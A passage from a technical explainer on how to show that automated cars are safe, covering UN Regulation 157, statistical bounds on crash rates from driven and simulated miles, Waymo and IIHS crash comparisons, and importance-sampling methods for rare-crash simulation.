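when the other car enters the lane. Multiplied by the closing speed, this is the distance needed to lose that speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, plus 0.35 seconds of travel. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second it comes to 11.8 metres. A driver who cuts in closer than that, gives less warning or brakes straight afterwards is outside the set that this clause covers.

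In conditions the clauses do not specify, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An appendix contains models of such a driver for deciding which collisions count as preventable. These models either brake fully or do not react, whereas careful people often slow down early when they see that a neighbouring vehicle may pull out. The models can therefore classify a crash as unavoidable when a careful person would have avoided it.

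The regulation also has a table of minimum following distances, which gives 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. With the values used above, the RSS formula gives 32.6 metres at that speed. If the follower can be relied on to brake at 5 metres per second squared instead of 4, the formula gives 24.3 metres, which is closer to the regulation's figure.

Regulation 157 remains in force in late 2026, and its working party approved further supplements in September for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). But broader rules may soon take over part of its role. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) gave notice of one of them, draft UN Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it will be considered adopted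 six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A supplement to Regulation 157, listed by GlobalAutoRegs for the June vote, exempts lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft of the accompanying global technical regulation again uses the competent and careful human driver as its minimum. This sets a level of performance but does not list the behaviour that a car must allow for, so an engineer who wants to prove that a car meets it must first decide how hard such a driver would expect the car ahead to brake.

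## What can random sampling establish, and how many runs does it take?

An engineer who cannot prove that a controller avoids every crash can still estimate how often it crashes. Plain Monte Carlo simulation does this by drawing $N$ encounters independently from the traffic model $p(w)$ and counting the number $K$ that end in a crash. The estimate of the crash probability $\gamma$ and its standard error, which is the typical distance between estimate and truth, are

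$$\hat\gamma = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{N}}$$

For rare crashes, the standard error as a fraction of $\gamma$ is close to $1/\sqrt{N\gamma}$. Since $N\gamma$ is the expected number of crashes, precision depends on how many crashes the simulation produces rather than the total number of runs. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million runs produce about 100 crashes and a standard error of about 10 per cent of $\gamma$. Halving that error takes four million runs. If the rate is one in 100 million, a million runs will almost certainly produce no crashes.

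### What follows from a clean record

A clean record still limits the crash probability. If each run crashes with probability $\gamma$, the chance of seeing no crash in $N$ independent runs is $(1-\gamma)^N$. At 95 per cent confidence, one can reject every $\gamma$ that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

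Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit on the Isuzu Trooper's injury rate came from the same calculation.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to road deaths, starting from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes far longer, because it requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

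Small safety improvements take much more driving to confirm than large ones. By the formula above, showing with 80 per cent confidence that a car is 90 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 1.5 billion miles with no deaths. If the car is only 20 per cent safer, a standard significance test at 95 per cent confidence requires roughly 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017) mistakenly gives 11 billion miles as the distance needed to show a 90 per cent improvement with 80 per cent confidence.

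### Driverless miles so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. Counting crashes regardless of fault, it compares its total with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method for counts, assuming the human rate is known.

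| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The largest reduction has the widest interval because it is based on only three crashes. The true count may be higher, since Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

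The intervals cover only random variation. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but the interval does not include the uncertainty in that correction. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent, so the direction of the result does not depend on it.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. It uses the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human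 drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3 per cent *higher* than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and its own comparison shows 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

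Part of the difference in injuries is because driverless cars often travel empty. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe crashes of all driverless operators and found that 28 per cent involved an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. The share was 44 per cent among occupied driverless cars, so empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the gap. They cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

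Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. A fleet that crashed twice as often could have the same mix, so this comparison can't show how often driverless cars crash.

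None of these comparisons establishes how often driverless cars are involved in fatal crashes. The human drivers in the IIHS data had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 involvements over 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo had none, which is weak evidence that its cars are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers.

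The same rate would give about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish its fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. If two of the three crashes in the table were fatal, the interval for the expected number of fatal crashes would extend to 7.2, which includes the human figure. If none were, it would extend to 3.7, which would put Waymo's rate below about 60 per cent of the human one. Neither result would establish that the 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes also applies to deaths.

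### Sample sizes from control theory

Control theorists turned to random sampling in the 1990s because exact robustness calculations, such as computing $\mu$, become intractable when a system has many uncertain parameters. Khargonekar and Tikku, and separately Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, worked out how many random parameter values an engineer has to try before a conclusion holds with a stated confidence. The number depends on whether the engineer wants to estimate a probability or a worst case.

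For a probability they used a bound named after the statistician Herman Chernoff. Whatever the true $\gamma$, the chance that the estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ requires

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence therefore takes about 26,500 runs.

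The bound for the worst case uses the same argument as the rule of three. Let $q$ be the level of harm that just 0.1 per cent of cases exceed. The engineer does not know $q$, but if at least one run lands among those cases, the worst run is above $q$, and at most 0.1 per cent of all cases can be worse than it. The chance that all $N$ runs miss the worst 0.1 per cent is $0.999^N$, which falls to 1 per cent at $N = 4{,}603$. In general,

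$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

Conformal prediction, a way of attaching error limits to the output of a trained network, relies on a similar argument about ranks.

| $\varepsilon$ (99% confidence) | Runs to estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$ | Runs after which at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases is worse than the worst one seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 459 |
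| 0.001 | 2.65 million | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 265 million | 46,050 |

Neither formula contains the number of parameters. Whether a run has two random parameters or two thousand, it produces one number, the harm, and the derivations use only the probability that this number falls on one side of a fixed level. By contrast, a grid with ten values for each of 30 parameters would need $10^{30}$ runs. Random sampling avoids such a grid, but its conclusion is uncertain. On average, up to one in a hundred engineers who follow the procedure will draw a false conclusion.

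The number of parameters does affect how far the worst run is from the true worst case. Suppose the harm is the sum of $n$ parameters, each equally likely to be anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, so the true worst case is $n$. With one parameter, the worst of 4,603 runs is almost exactly 1. With 30 parameters, it is typically about 11, far below the true worst case of 30. The bound holds in both cases, since far fewer than 0.1 per cent of the combinations come close to 30. The same happens with steering, because the worst input for a swaying vehicle reverses at particular moments, while steering that varies randomly from one instant to the next mostly cancels out. A search that follows the slope of the harm, such as Ma and Peng's, can find a manoeuvre that random sampling would almost never produce.

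### An adaptive cruise control

*Probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2005) applies the Chernoff bound to a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres apart, when the lead car brakes to a standstill. The cruise control can brake at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared. The lead car's acceleration follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5 metres per second squared, cut off at 10 in either direction. This case is simple enough to solve directly. Unless the driver steps in, the cars collide whenever the lead car brakes harder than 3.015 metres per second squared.

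To estimate the share of safe cases to within 0.03 with 98 per cent confidence, the Chernoff bound requires 2,559 runs. Gietelink and colleagues carried out 500 experiments of 100 runs each. Ten of the 500 estimates were off by more than 0.03, which is the 2 per cent that 98 per cent confidence allows, so 100 runs were enough. The bound is so much higher partly because it has to hold for every possible probability, including one half, where estimates vary most. Here about 97.8 per cent of cases were safe, which made the variance about eleven times smaller than at one half, but an engineer does not know this before sampling. Importance sampling, which drew hard braking more often, reduced the variance by a further factor of 3.5.

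Gietelink and colleagues also point out that checking the worst case takes fewer samples, but their example shows that such a check may reveal little. With 4,603 runs, one can be 99 per cent confident that the hardest braking in the sample is at least 4.6 metres per second squared, which leads to an impact at about 13 metres per second. The model, however, allows braking at up to 10 metres per second squared, which leads to an impact at about 22 metres per second (79 km/h). The sampling bound would be equally valid if the model allowed far worse impacts.

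### From near-collisions to collisions

Near-collisions are much more common than collisions, and *extreme value theory* is a way to extrapolate from near-collisions to collisions. Hydrologists apply it to records of past floods to estimate the height of one that has not yet occurred. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, applies it to driving.

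The method needs a *threat metric*, a number that measures how close a situation came to a crash. One that Åsljung uses is the brake threat number, the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking it can manage. At a value of 1 the car can only just stop in time. The engineer picks a high threshold $u$, records every situation in which the metric $X$ exceeds it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

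$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left( 1 + \xi\, \frac{x-u}{\sigma} \right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Under broad conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches this form whatever the rest of it looks like. The scale $\sigma$ describes how quickly near-collisions become rarer as they become more severe, and the shape $\xi$ describes whether that decline slows or speeds up. Multiplying the frequency of near-collisions by the fitted probability that one reaches $x = 1$ gives an estimated collision frequency, even if no collision has occurred.

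The result is very sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose a fleet records 200 situations above a threshold of 0.5 in a million kilometres, and the fitted scale is 0.05:

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated collision frequency |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Never |
| 0 | One per 110 million km |
| 0.1 | One per 5 million km |

With 200 near-collisions, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish between these three rows. A negative $\xi$ implies that the metric has a maximum, at $u - \sigma/\xi$, so the fit also estimates the worst case. However, the next situation on the road may exceed that estimate.

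Åsljung compared several threat metrics and found that the best one, which related to the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable, gave credible estimates. The choice of metric matters because the extrapolation assumes that collisions are more severe versions of the recorded near-collisions. A car that brakes slightly too late may produce many close calls before it crashes, but one whose camera fails to register a pedestrian may drive perfectly until the impact, and its record of near-collisions would then give no warning.

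Åsljung also proposes using the method to monitor a fleet already on the road. In a simulated development project, this monitoring substantially reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function, compared with counting actual collisions.

### The assumptions behind the count

All these calculations assume independent samples. A simulation can meet this assumption by drawing every encounter afresh, but developers often make many variations of a few recorded scenes. If an engineer varies each of 100 scenes 100 times and the scene largely determines the outcome, the 10,000 runs may provide little more information than 100 independent ones. With no failures, the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Cars on the road that share the same software are not independent either, because one unusual event, such as a citywide power cut,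 can disrupt many of them at once.

More runs also do not correct a wrong traffic model. In the Delft example, raising the standard deviation of the lead car's acceleration from 1.5 to 1.8 metres per second squared raises the share of collisions from 2.2 to 4.7 per cent. With 26,500 runs, the Chernoff bound would limit the sampling error to one percentage point, but using the wrong standard deviation would still shift the result by 2.5 points. Gietelink and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the models and distributions, and propose repeating the most informative cases with a real vehicle in a laboratory. Real driving needs no traffic model, but its results apply only to similar roads and traffic. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, where the company has driven few miles so far.

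Finally, the software has to stay the same while the miles are counted. Waymo pools the mileage from all its releases because splitting it would leave too little for each, and it uses separate tests to decide whether a new release is ready. The pooled figures describe the fleet's history well, but they don't show that the latest version is as good as the earlier ones. If a new version drove 10 million miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate in RAND's calculation. Åsljung notes that driving the full distance again before every release does not scale.

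The rule of three doesn't account for engineers' other reasons to trust a new version. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher argues that the realistic question is how much driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose a car either matches the human death rate or has a tenth of it, and then drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who gave the safer possibility a 50 per cent chance beforehand should now give it 73 per cent, and someone who started at 90 per cent should now be at 96. Later work by the researcher's group allows for changes to the car or its use, but according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* strong claims remain hard to prove, and the confidence that safe driving can justify still depends heavily on prior confidence.

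## How does the likeliest crash connect worst-case analysis with crash probability?

If a vehicle model is linear and its disturbances follow a normal distribution, one optimisation gives both a worst-case margin and a crash probability. It finds the smallest disturbance that causes a crash, which is also the most likely of those that do. Engineers can then centre their *importance sampling* on that disturbance. This can replace millions of runs with a few hundred, but it can also give a crash probability that looks precise and is far too low.

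### The smallest disturbance that causes a crash

Let the lead driver's behaviour during one encounter consist of $n$ random values $w_1, \dots, w_n$, such as the unpredictable part of the acceleration in each time step. If they are independent and each is measured in standard deviations, their joint probability density is

$$p(w) = (2\pi)^{-n/2}\, e^{-\|w\|^2/2}, \qquad \|w\|^2 = w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2$$

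The density depends only on the size $\|w\|$ and falls as the size grows, so the likeliest behaviour that leads to a crash is the smallest one. In a linear model, the gap lost by the end of the encounter is a weighted sum $g^\top w$, and the cars collide if it reaches the starting gap $d$. The likeliest crash therefore solves

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; g^\top w \ge d, \qquad w^* = \frac{d}{\|g\|^2}\, g, \qquad \beta = \|w^*\| = \frac{d}{\|g\|}$$

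Here $\|g\|$ is the final-output gain, the most gap that a disturbance of size 1 can remove. For worst-case analysis, $\beta$ is a margin, because no disturbance smaller than $\beta$ can cause a crash. It also fixes the crash probability. The lost gap is a sum of independent normal values, so it is itself normal, with standard deviation $\|g\|$. A crash requires a loss of $\beta$ standard deviations, which gives

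$$\gamma = P(g^\top w \ge d) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

where $\Phi(-\beta)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $-\beta$. With a gap of 40 metres and a gain of 10 metres, $\beta$ is 4 and the crash probability is about 3.2 in 100,000.

The likeliest crash has the same timing as the worst input of linear theory, but its values are proportional to the matching entries of $g$ instead of switching between two extremes. The driver therefore deviates most when a deviation has the most effect.

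A large disturbance is not necessarily dangerous. In an encounter with 119 time steps, ordinary fluctuations give the disturbance a typical size of $\sqrt{119}$, or about 11, but their effects on the gap mostly cancel. No disturbance smaller than 4 causes a crash, so if the disturbance set $W$ contains only these, the bound $\gamma \le P(w \notin W)$ is valid. But it is useless, because nearly every encounter lies outside $W$, so the bound is close to 1, while only one encounter in 31,600 ends in a crash.

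### Sampling around the likeliest crash

Plain simulation needs about 100 crashes for a standard error of 10 per cent of $\gamma$. When $\beta$ is 4, that takes 3.2 million runs. Importance sampling draws from another density $q$ that produces more crashes. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the crash probability unchanged:

$$\gamma = \int_{\text{crash}} p(w)\,dw = \int_{\text{crash}} \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\, q(w)\,dw$$

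The engineer can therefore draw $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from $q$ and count each crash as $L = p/q$ of a crash:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} I(w_i)\, L(w_i), \qquad L(w) = \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where each $w_i$ is now a whole encounter, and $I$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call $L$ the *likelihood ratio*. The estimate is correct on average for every $q$ that can produce all the crashes that $p$ can produce.

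Suppose $q$ is a normal distribution centred on $w^*$, with $\beta = 4$. If $z$ is the part of $w$ that points in the direction of $w^*$, a crash means $z \ge 4$, and the ratio of the two densities is

$$L = e^{-\|w\|^2/2 \,+\, \|w - w^*\|^2/2} = e^{8 - 4z}$$

Half of the runs now crash. A run that only just crashes counts as 1/2,981 of a crash, and one that reaches $z = 5$ counts as about 1/163,000. The mean square contribution per run is $e^{16}\,\Phi(-8)$, or $5.5\gamma^2$, and subtracting the squared mean, $\gamma^2$, leaves a variance of $4.5\gamma^2$. The relative standard error after $N$ runs is therefore $\sqrt{4.5/N}$, which falls to 10 per cent after about 450 runs.

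| $\beta$ | Crash probability | Plain runs for a 10% standard error | Runs centred on the likeliest crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 million | 570 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 690 |

Each additional standard deviation of margin multiplies the number of plain runs needed by a factor that rises from 43 to 290, but adds only about 120 to the number of centred runs needed.

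### Accelerated evaluation of car-following

Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to car-following in 2016 and called it *accelerated evaluation*. The lead-car model they fitted to 163,332 recorded episodes is

$$a(k+1) = 0.034 + 0.852\,a(k) - 0.0014\,v(k) + u_h(k)$$

where $a$ is the lead car's acceleration, $v$ its speed, and $u_h$ a normal random term with a standard deviation of 0.39 metres per second squared. An encounter lasts up to 119 steps of 0.3 seconds. Because the follower and its controller are linear too, the gap at any step is a linear function of the random terms before it.

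For each step at which a crash might happen, a computer finds the most likely sequence of random terms that closes the gap by then. This is the minimisation above with extra limits. For example, the lead car cannot brake harder than 9.81 metres per second squared, and no random term can exceed 1.2. Minimising a sum of squares under linear limits is a convex *quadratic program*, so any local optimum is also a global one, unlike in Ma and Peng's search for realistic vehicles. The test then adds the optimal sequence to the averages of the lead car's random terms, which still vary randomly around these new averages.

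A bias calculated for a crash at step 60 would seldom produce one at step 30 or step 110. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated a separate bias for every feasible end time and chose one at random for each run. The likelihood ratio has to take account of all the biases that could have produced the run:

$$L(w) = \frac{p(w)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k} q_k(w)}$$

where $q_k$ is the density with the bias for step $k$ and $M$ is the number of feasible end times. They ran both methods until the estimate was within 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence.

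| Event | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 |
| Conflict (gap below 9 metres) | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 |

The estimates agreed with those from plain simulation. As in the Gaussian example, rarity hardly affects the number of accelerated runs, so the large ratio of plain to accelerated runs for crashes mainly reflects how rare crashes are. Plain simulation needs about 41 crashes for this precision, so the number of plain runs implies roughly one crash in ten million encounters. The ideal Gaussian case with that probability would need about 240 runs. The accelerated simulation needed more, probably in part because its runs were spread over many possible end times.

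Zhao and colleagues also tried making the lead car more erratic by drawing each random term from a uniform distribution six standard deviations wide, but a million runs did not give a stable crash rate. The fluctuations mostly cancelled out, and the likelihood ratios became so uneven that a few runs could outweigh all the others. Each step multiplies the mean square of the ratios by about 1.7, so it grows by a factor of roughly $10^{27}$ over 119 steps.

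The automated vehicle in this study was a simple linear controller. It set the drive force from the error in the gap, the accumulated error and the closing speed, and the car responded with a fixed lag. The quadratic program needs matrices that describe this behaviour, including the controller's settings. The speed-up therefore shows what importance sampling can achieve when the engineer knows the whole system and can describe it with such matrices, which is not the case for commercial driving software.

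### When the shortcut fails

Suppose there are two ways to crash, one when $z$ rises above 4 and the other when it falls below $-4$. The true probability of a crash is 6.3 in 100,000. If the engineer samples only around 4, a run lands below $-4$ with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. In practice this never happens, so the estimate settles at 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 10 per cent. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because such a run would count as at least 26 billion crashes. If the overlooked crash began at $-3$, the estimate would be about 44 times too low. An optimiser that stops at a local solution can cause this error.

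*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the data may not reveal this kind of error. When a sampler misses one of the separate crash regions, the runs can look consistent with one another while the estimate is far too low. The paper corrects this by sampling around the most likely point of every crash region (its *dominating point*) and using the combined density in the likelihood ratio. In the symmetric example, drawing half the runs around 4 and half around $-4$ again gives a 10 per cent standard error after 450 runs, but the engineer has to know that both regions exist.

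Curved boundaries cause a different error. The formula $\Phi(-\beta)$ assumes that a straight boundary separates crashes from safe encounters. The likeliest crash has size 4 in all these cases:

| Condition for a crash | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| One combined effect exceeds 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| Two independent effects both exceed 2.83 | 1 in 183,000 |
| Two effects have a combined size above 4, in any direction | 1 in 3,000 |
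| Ten effects have a combined size above 4, in any direction | 1 in 10 |

The worst-case margin is the same in every row, but the crash probability varies by a factor of more than 18,000. Importance sampling can correct for a slightly curved boundary because it simulates the crashes instead of relying on the formula. But when the region wraps around the origin, sampling near one point misses the other side.

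An error in the traffic model affects the estimated crash probability more when crashes are rare, because the probability then depends on the far tail of the distribution. If the true standard deviations are 20 per cent larger than assumed, the margin falls from 4 to 3.33 and the crash probability rises by a factor of 13.5. In Gietelink and colleagues' cruise-control study, where crashes were common, the same change only doubled the probability.

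The Michigan lead-car model is weak at representing extreme braking. Its accelerations have a standard deviation of about 0.75 metres per second squared, so braking at 6 metres per second squared is an eight-sigma event. Under the normal distribution, a driver would brake that hard about once in ten million years of continuous driving, yet people do so in emergency stops. Zhao and colleagues also smoothed the measured acceleration over 1.6 seconds before fitting the model, which lowers the peaks of short, hard braking. Their likelihood ratio correctly converts the biased results into estimates under this model, but any errors in the model remain in those estimates.

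### Searching without a vehicle model

When the driving software is a black box, the sampler has to learn from simulation results where the crashes are. The *cross-entropy method* does this in rounds:

1. Draw traffic situations from the current distribution, starting with the natural one.
2. Rank them by how close they came to a collision and keep the most dangerous few per cent.
3. Move the distribution towards those cases, using likelihood ratios to favour the ones that are more probable in real traffic.
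4. After the last round, draw a new sample and calculate the weighted estimate.

The ideal distribution would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every crash would then have a weight of exactly $\gamma$, so a single run would give $\gamma$. Constructing that distribution requires knowing $\gamma$, so the method uses the closest match within a limited family of distributions.

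O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied this approach to neural-network driving software in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, five of them imitating human drivers recorded there. In the adjusted traffic, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20 per cent faster. Adjusting the traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

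The gain is much smaller than in the linear study. The simulation had around 500 random inputs, and O'Kelly and colleagues restricted how far their distribution could move, partly to keep the likelihood ratios numerically stable. The comparison also includes only the final samples, not the runs used to tune the distribution. For the version of the software that used no camera, tuning took 500,000 runs, five times as many as the estimate itself.

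The published estimates may also be too low. O'Kelly and colleagues compare weighted estimates with plain ones for two driving systems at four danger thresholds each. The weighted estimate is lower in seven of the eight comparisons. In one, the weighted estimate is 19 per 100,000 (standard error 3) and the plain estimate is 43 per 100,000 (standard error 9). The comparisons are not independent, because the thresholds share the same runs, but a sampler that missed some kinds of dangerous event would produce this pattern.

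*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, describes a method that reaches rare crashes in small steps, starting with normal traffic and moving through increasingly dangerous distributions. The crash probability is a product of ratios between neighbouring distributions, none of them very small. For example, a probability of one in 31,600 is about $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.32$. With $N$ simulated cases per step and $K$ steps, the relative mean-square error is at most about $2KD/N$, where $D$ is larger when neighbouring distributions overlap poorly.

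The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $1/\gamma$, so the computation remains manageable even for very rare crashes. However, the error limit assumes that the samples are large and that the random moves between cases have explored each distribution thoroughly. If two kinds of crash are far apart, those moves may never get from one to the other. The method also needs the slope of the safety measure with respect to the inputs, which a black-box simulator may not provide.

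Another improvement is to let the sampling bias respond to events during the run. Zhao and colleagues fixed the bias before each encounter, as a function of time. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes it depend on the current state, much as the worst disturbance does in linear theory. In the paper's tests, the method's estimates had a bias below 10 per cent and at most half the variance of the alternatives.

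### Bounding the crash probability from above

An engineer who may have missed some crash regions can still aim for an upper bound on the crash probability. Arief and colleagues do this by assuming that if a disturbance causes a crash, so does any other that is at least as large in every component. Under this assumption, a safe run implies that every disturbance no larger in any component is also safe.

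The method first simulates a batch of cases and marks every case that the safe runs rule out. It trains a neural network to separate crashes from safe cases, then lowers the network's threshold until the predicted crash region covers everything not ruled out, so that it over-approximates the true crash region. Because the network is piecewise linear, an optimiser can find all the predicted region's dominating points. Importance sampling around these points estimates the region's probability, which is an upper bound on the crash probability. A poor network loosens this bound but does not invalidate it.

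In a two-dimensional test with two crash regions, a basic cross-entropy method underestimated the crash probability by about 50 per cent while often reporting a relative error below 5 per cent. The new upper and lower bounds contained the true value. Arief and colleagues then tested a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, against a lead car with 15 random accelerations in a minute. They calculate that checking whether its crash probability is below $10^{-8}$ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, while plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

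The assumption about harsher disturbances is doubtful for real vehicles, since some vehicles in NHTSA's rollover tests tipped up only at the smaller steering angle. In the car-following study, the order of the lead car's inputs mattered as well as their size. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for such cases. A follow-up, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), loosens the requirement that the learned region contain every crash, which makes the bound less conservative but also less certain. One of its estimators came very close to the true risk with about 1/650 as many runs as plain simulation.

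*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a learned model to check starting states. In an adaptive cruise control example, the dangerous starting states formed a thin region near the edge of a set proposed as safe, where ordinary samples seldom fall. Sampling mostly from this region reduced the error almost in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for ordinary sampling. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about ten times the runs instead of a hundred. In a quadrotor example, the learned region missed some of the failures.

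### Traffic that learns to test a car

Any of the many road users on a city street could cause a crash at any moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when and how often a simulated vehicle should do something dangerous. All other vehicles drive as recorded traffic does.

The training aims to reduce the variance of the crash estimate. If $b$ is the density of the traffic used to collect training data and $q$ that of the traffic being learned, each run receives the reward

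$$r = -\,I(w)\,\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\,\frac{p(w)}{b(w)}$$

The average of this over runs drawn from $b$ is the negative of the mean square that determined the number of runs in the Gaussian example. The network therefore does best by making the estimate as precise as possible, not by causing as many crashes as possible.

Feng and colleagues had to solve two problems before the network could learn this. Nearly all moments in traffic are irrelevant to a crash, so they trained only on the critical ones. In a related task of provoking crashes, this filtering removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and a network trained on the full data learned nothing. They also found that the test traffic underestimated the crash rate if the network collected its own training data as it learned. In theory, the best training data concentrate on the crashes that the test traffic would rarely produce. They solved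 this problem by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

Estimating the crash rate of a simulated car over 400 metres of two-lane highway took an average of 91,000 tests in the learned traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the learned traffic, but the number of tests fell only about 2,100-fold because the crashes had very different weights. The same test traffic also gave an accurate result for a second driving model without retraining. Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks, where it responded to simulated vehicles around it.

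The Michigan group has since used this approach to propose a safety assessment that an independent tester would carry out. It runs in an open-source simulator described in *TeraSim* (2025). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how they make the simulated human drivers crash realistically. Each driver occasionally overlooks a neighbouring vehicle, and an optimiser adjusts how often the various errors happen until the mix of crash types resembles that in real records.

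The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for this traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The group tuned the drivers' errors to crash data, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The match also doesn't show how people would behave around an automated car.

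The assessment estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, about 1,000 times the human rate. At one crash every 332 miles, plain simulation would reach 100 crashes after about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. It is much more useful for a car that crashes as rarely as a person does, but then it matters how the method chooses dangerous manoeuvres. The method uses a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the tested car, so it may not oversample situations that people handle easily and the software does not. The estimate can still be correct on average, but those crashes would be as rare in the simulation as on the road.

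### Diffusion models and a commercial truck

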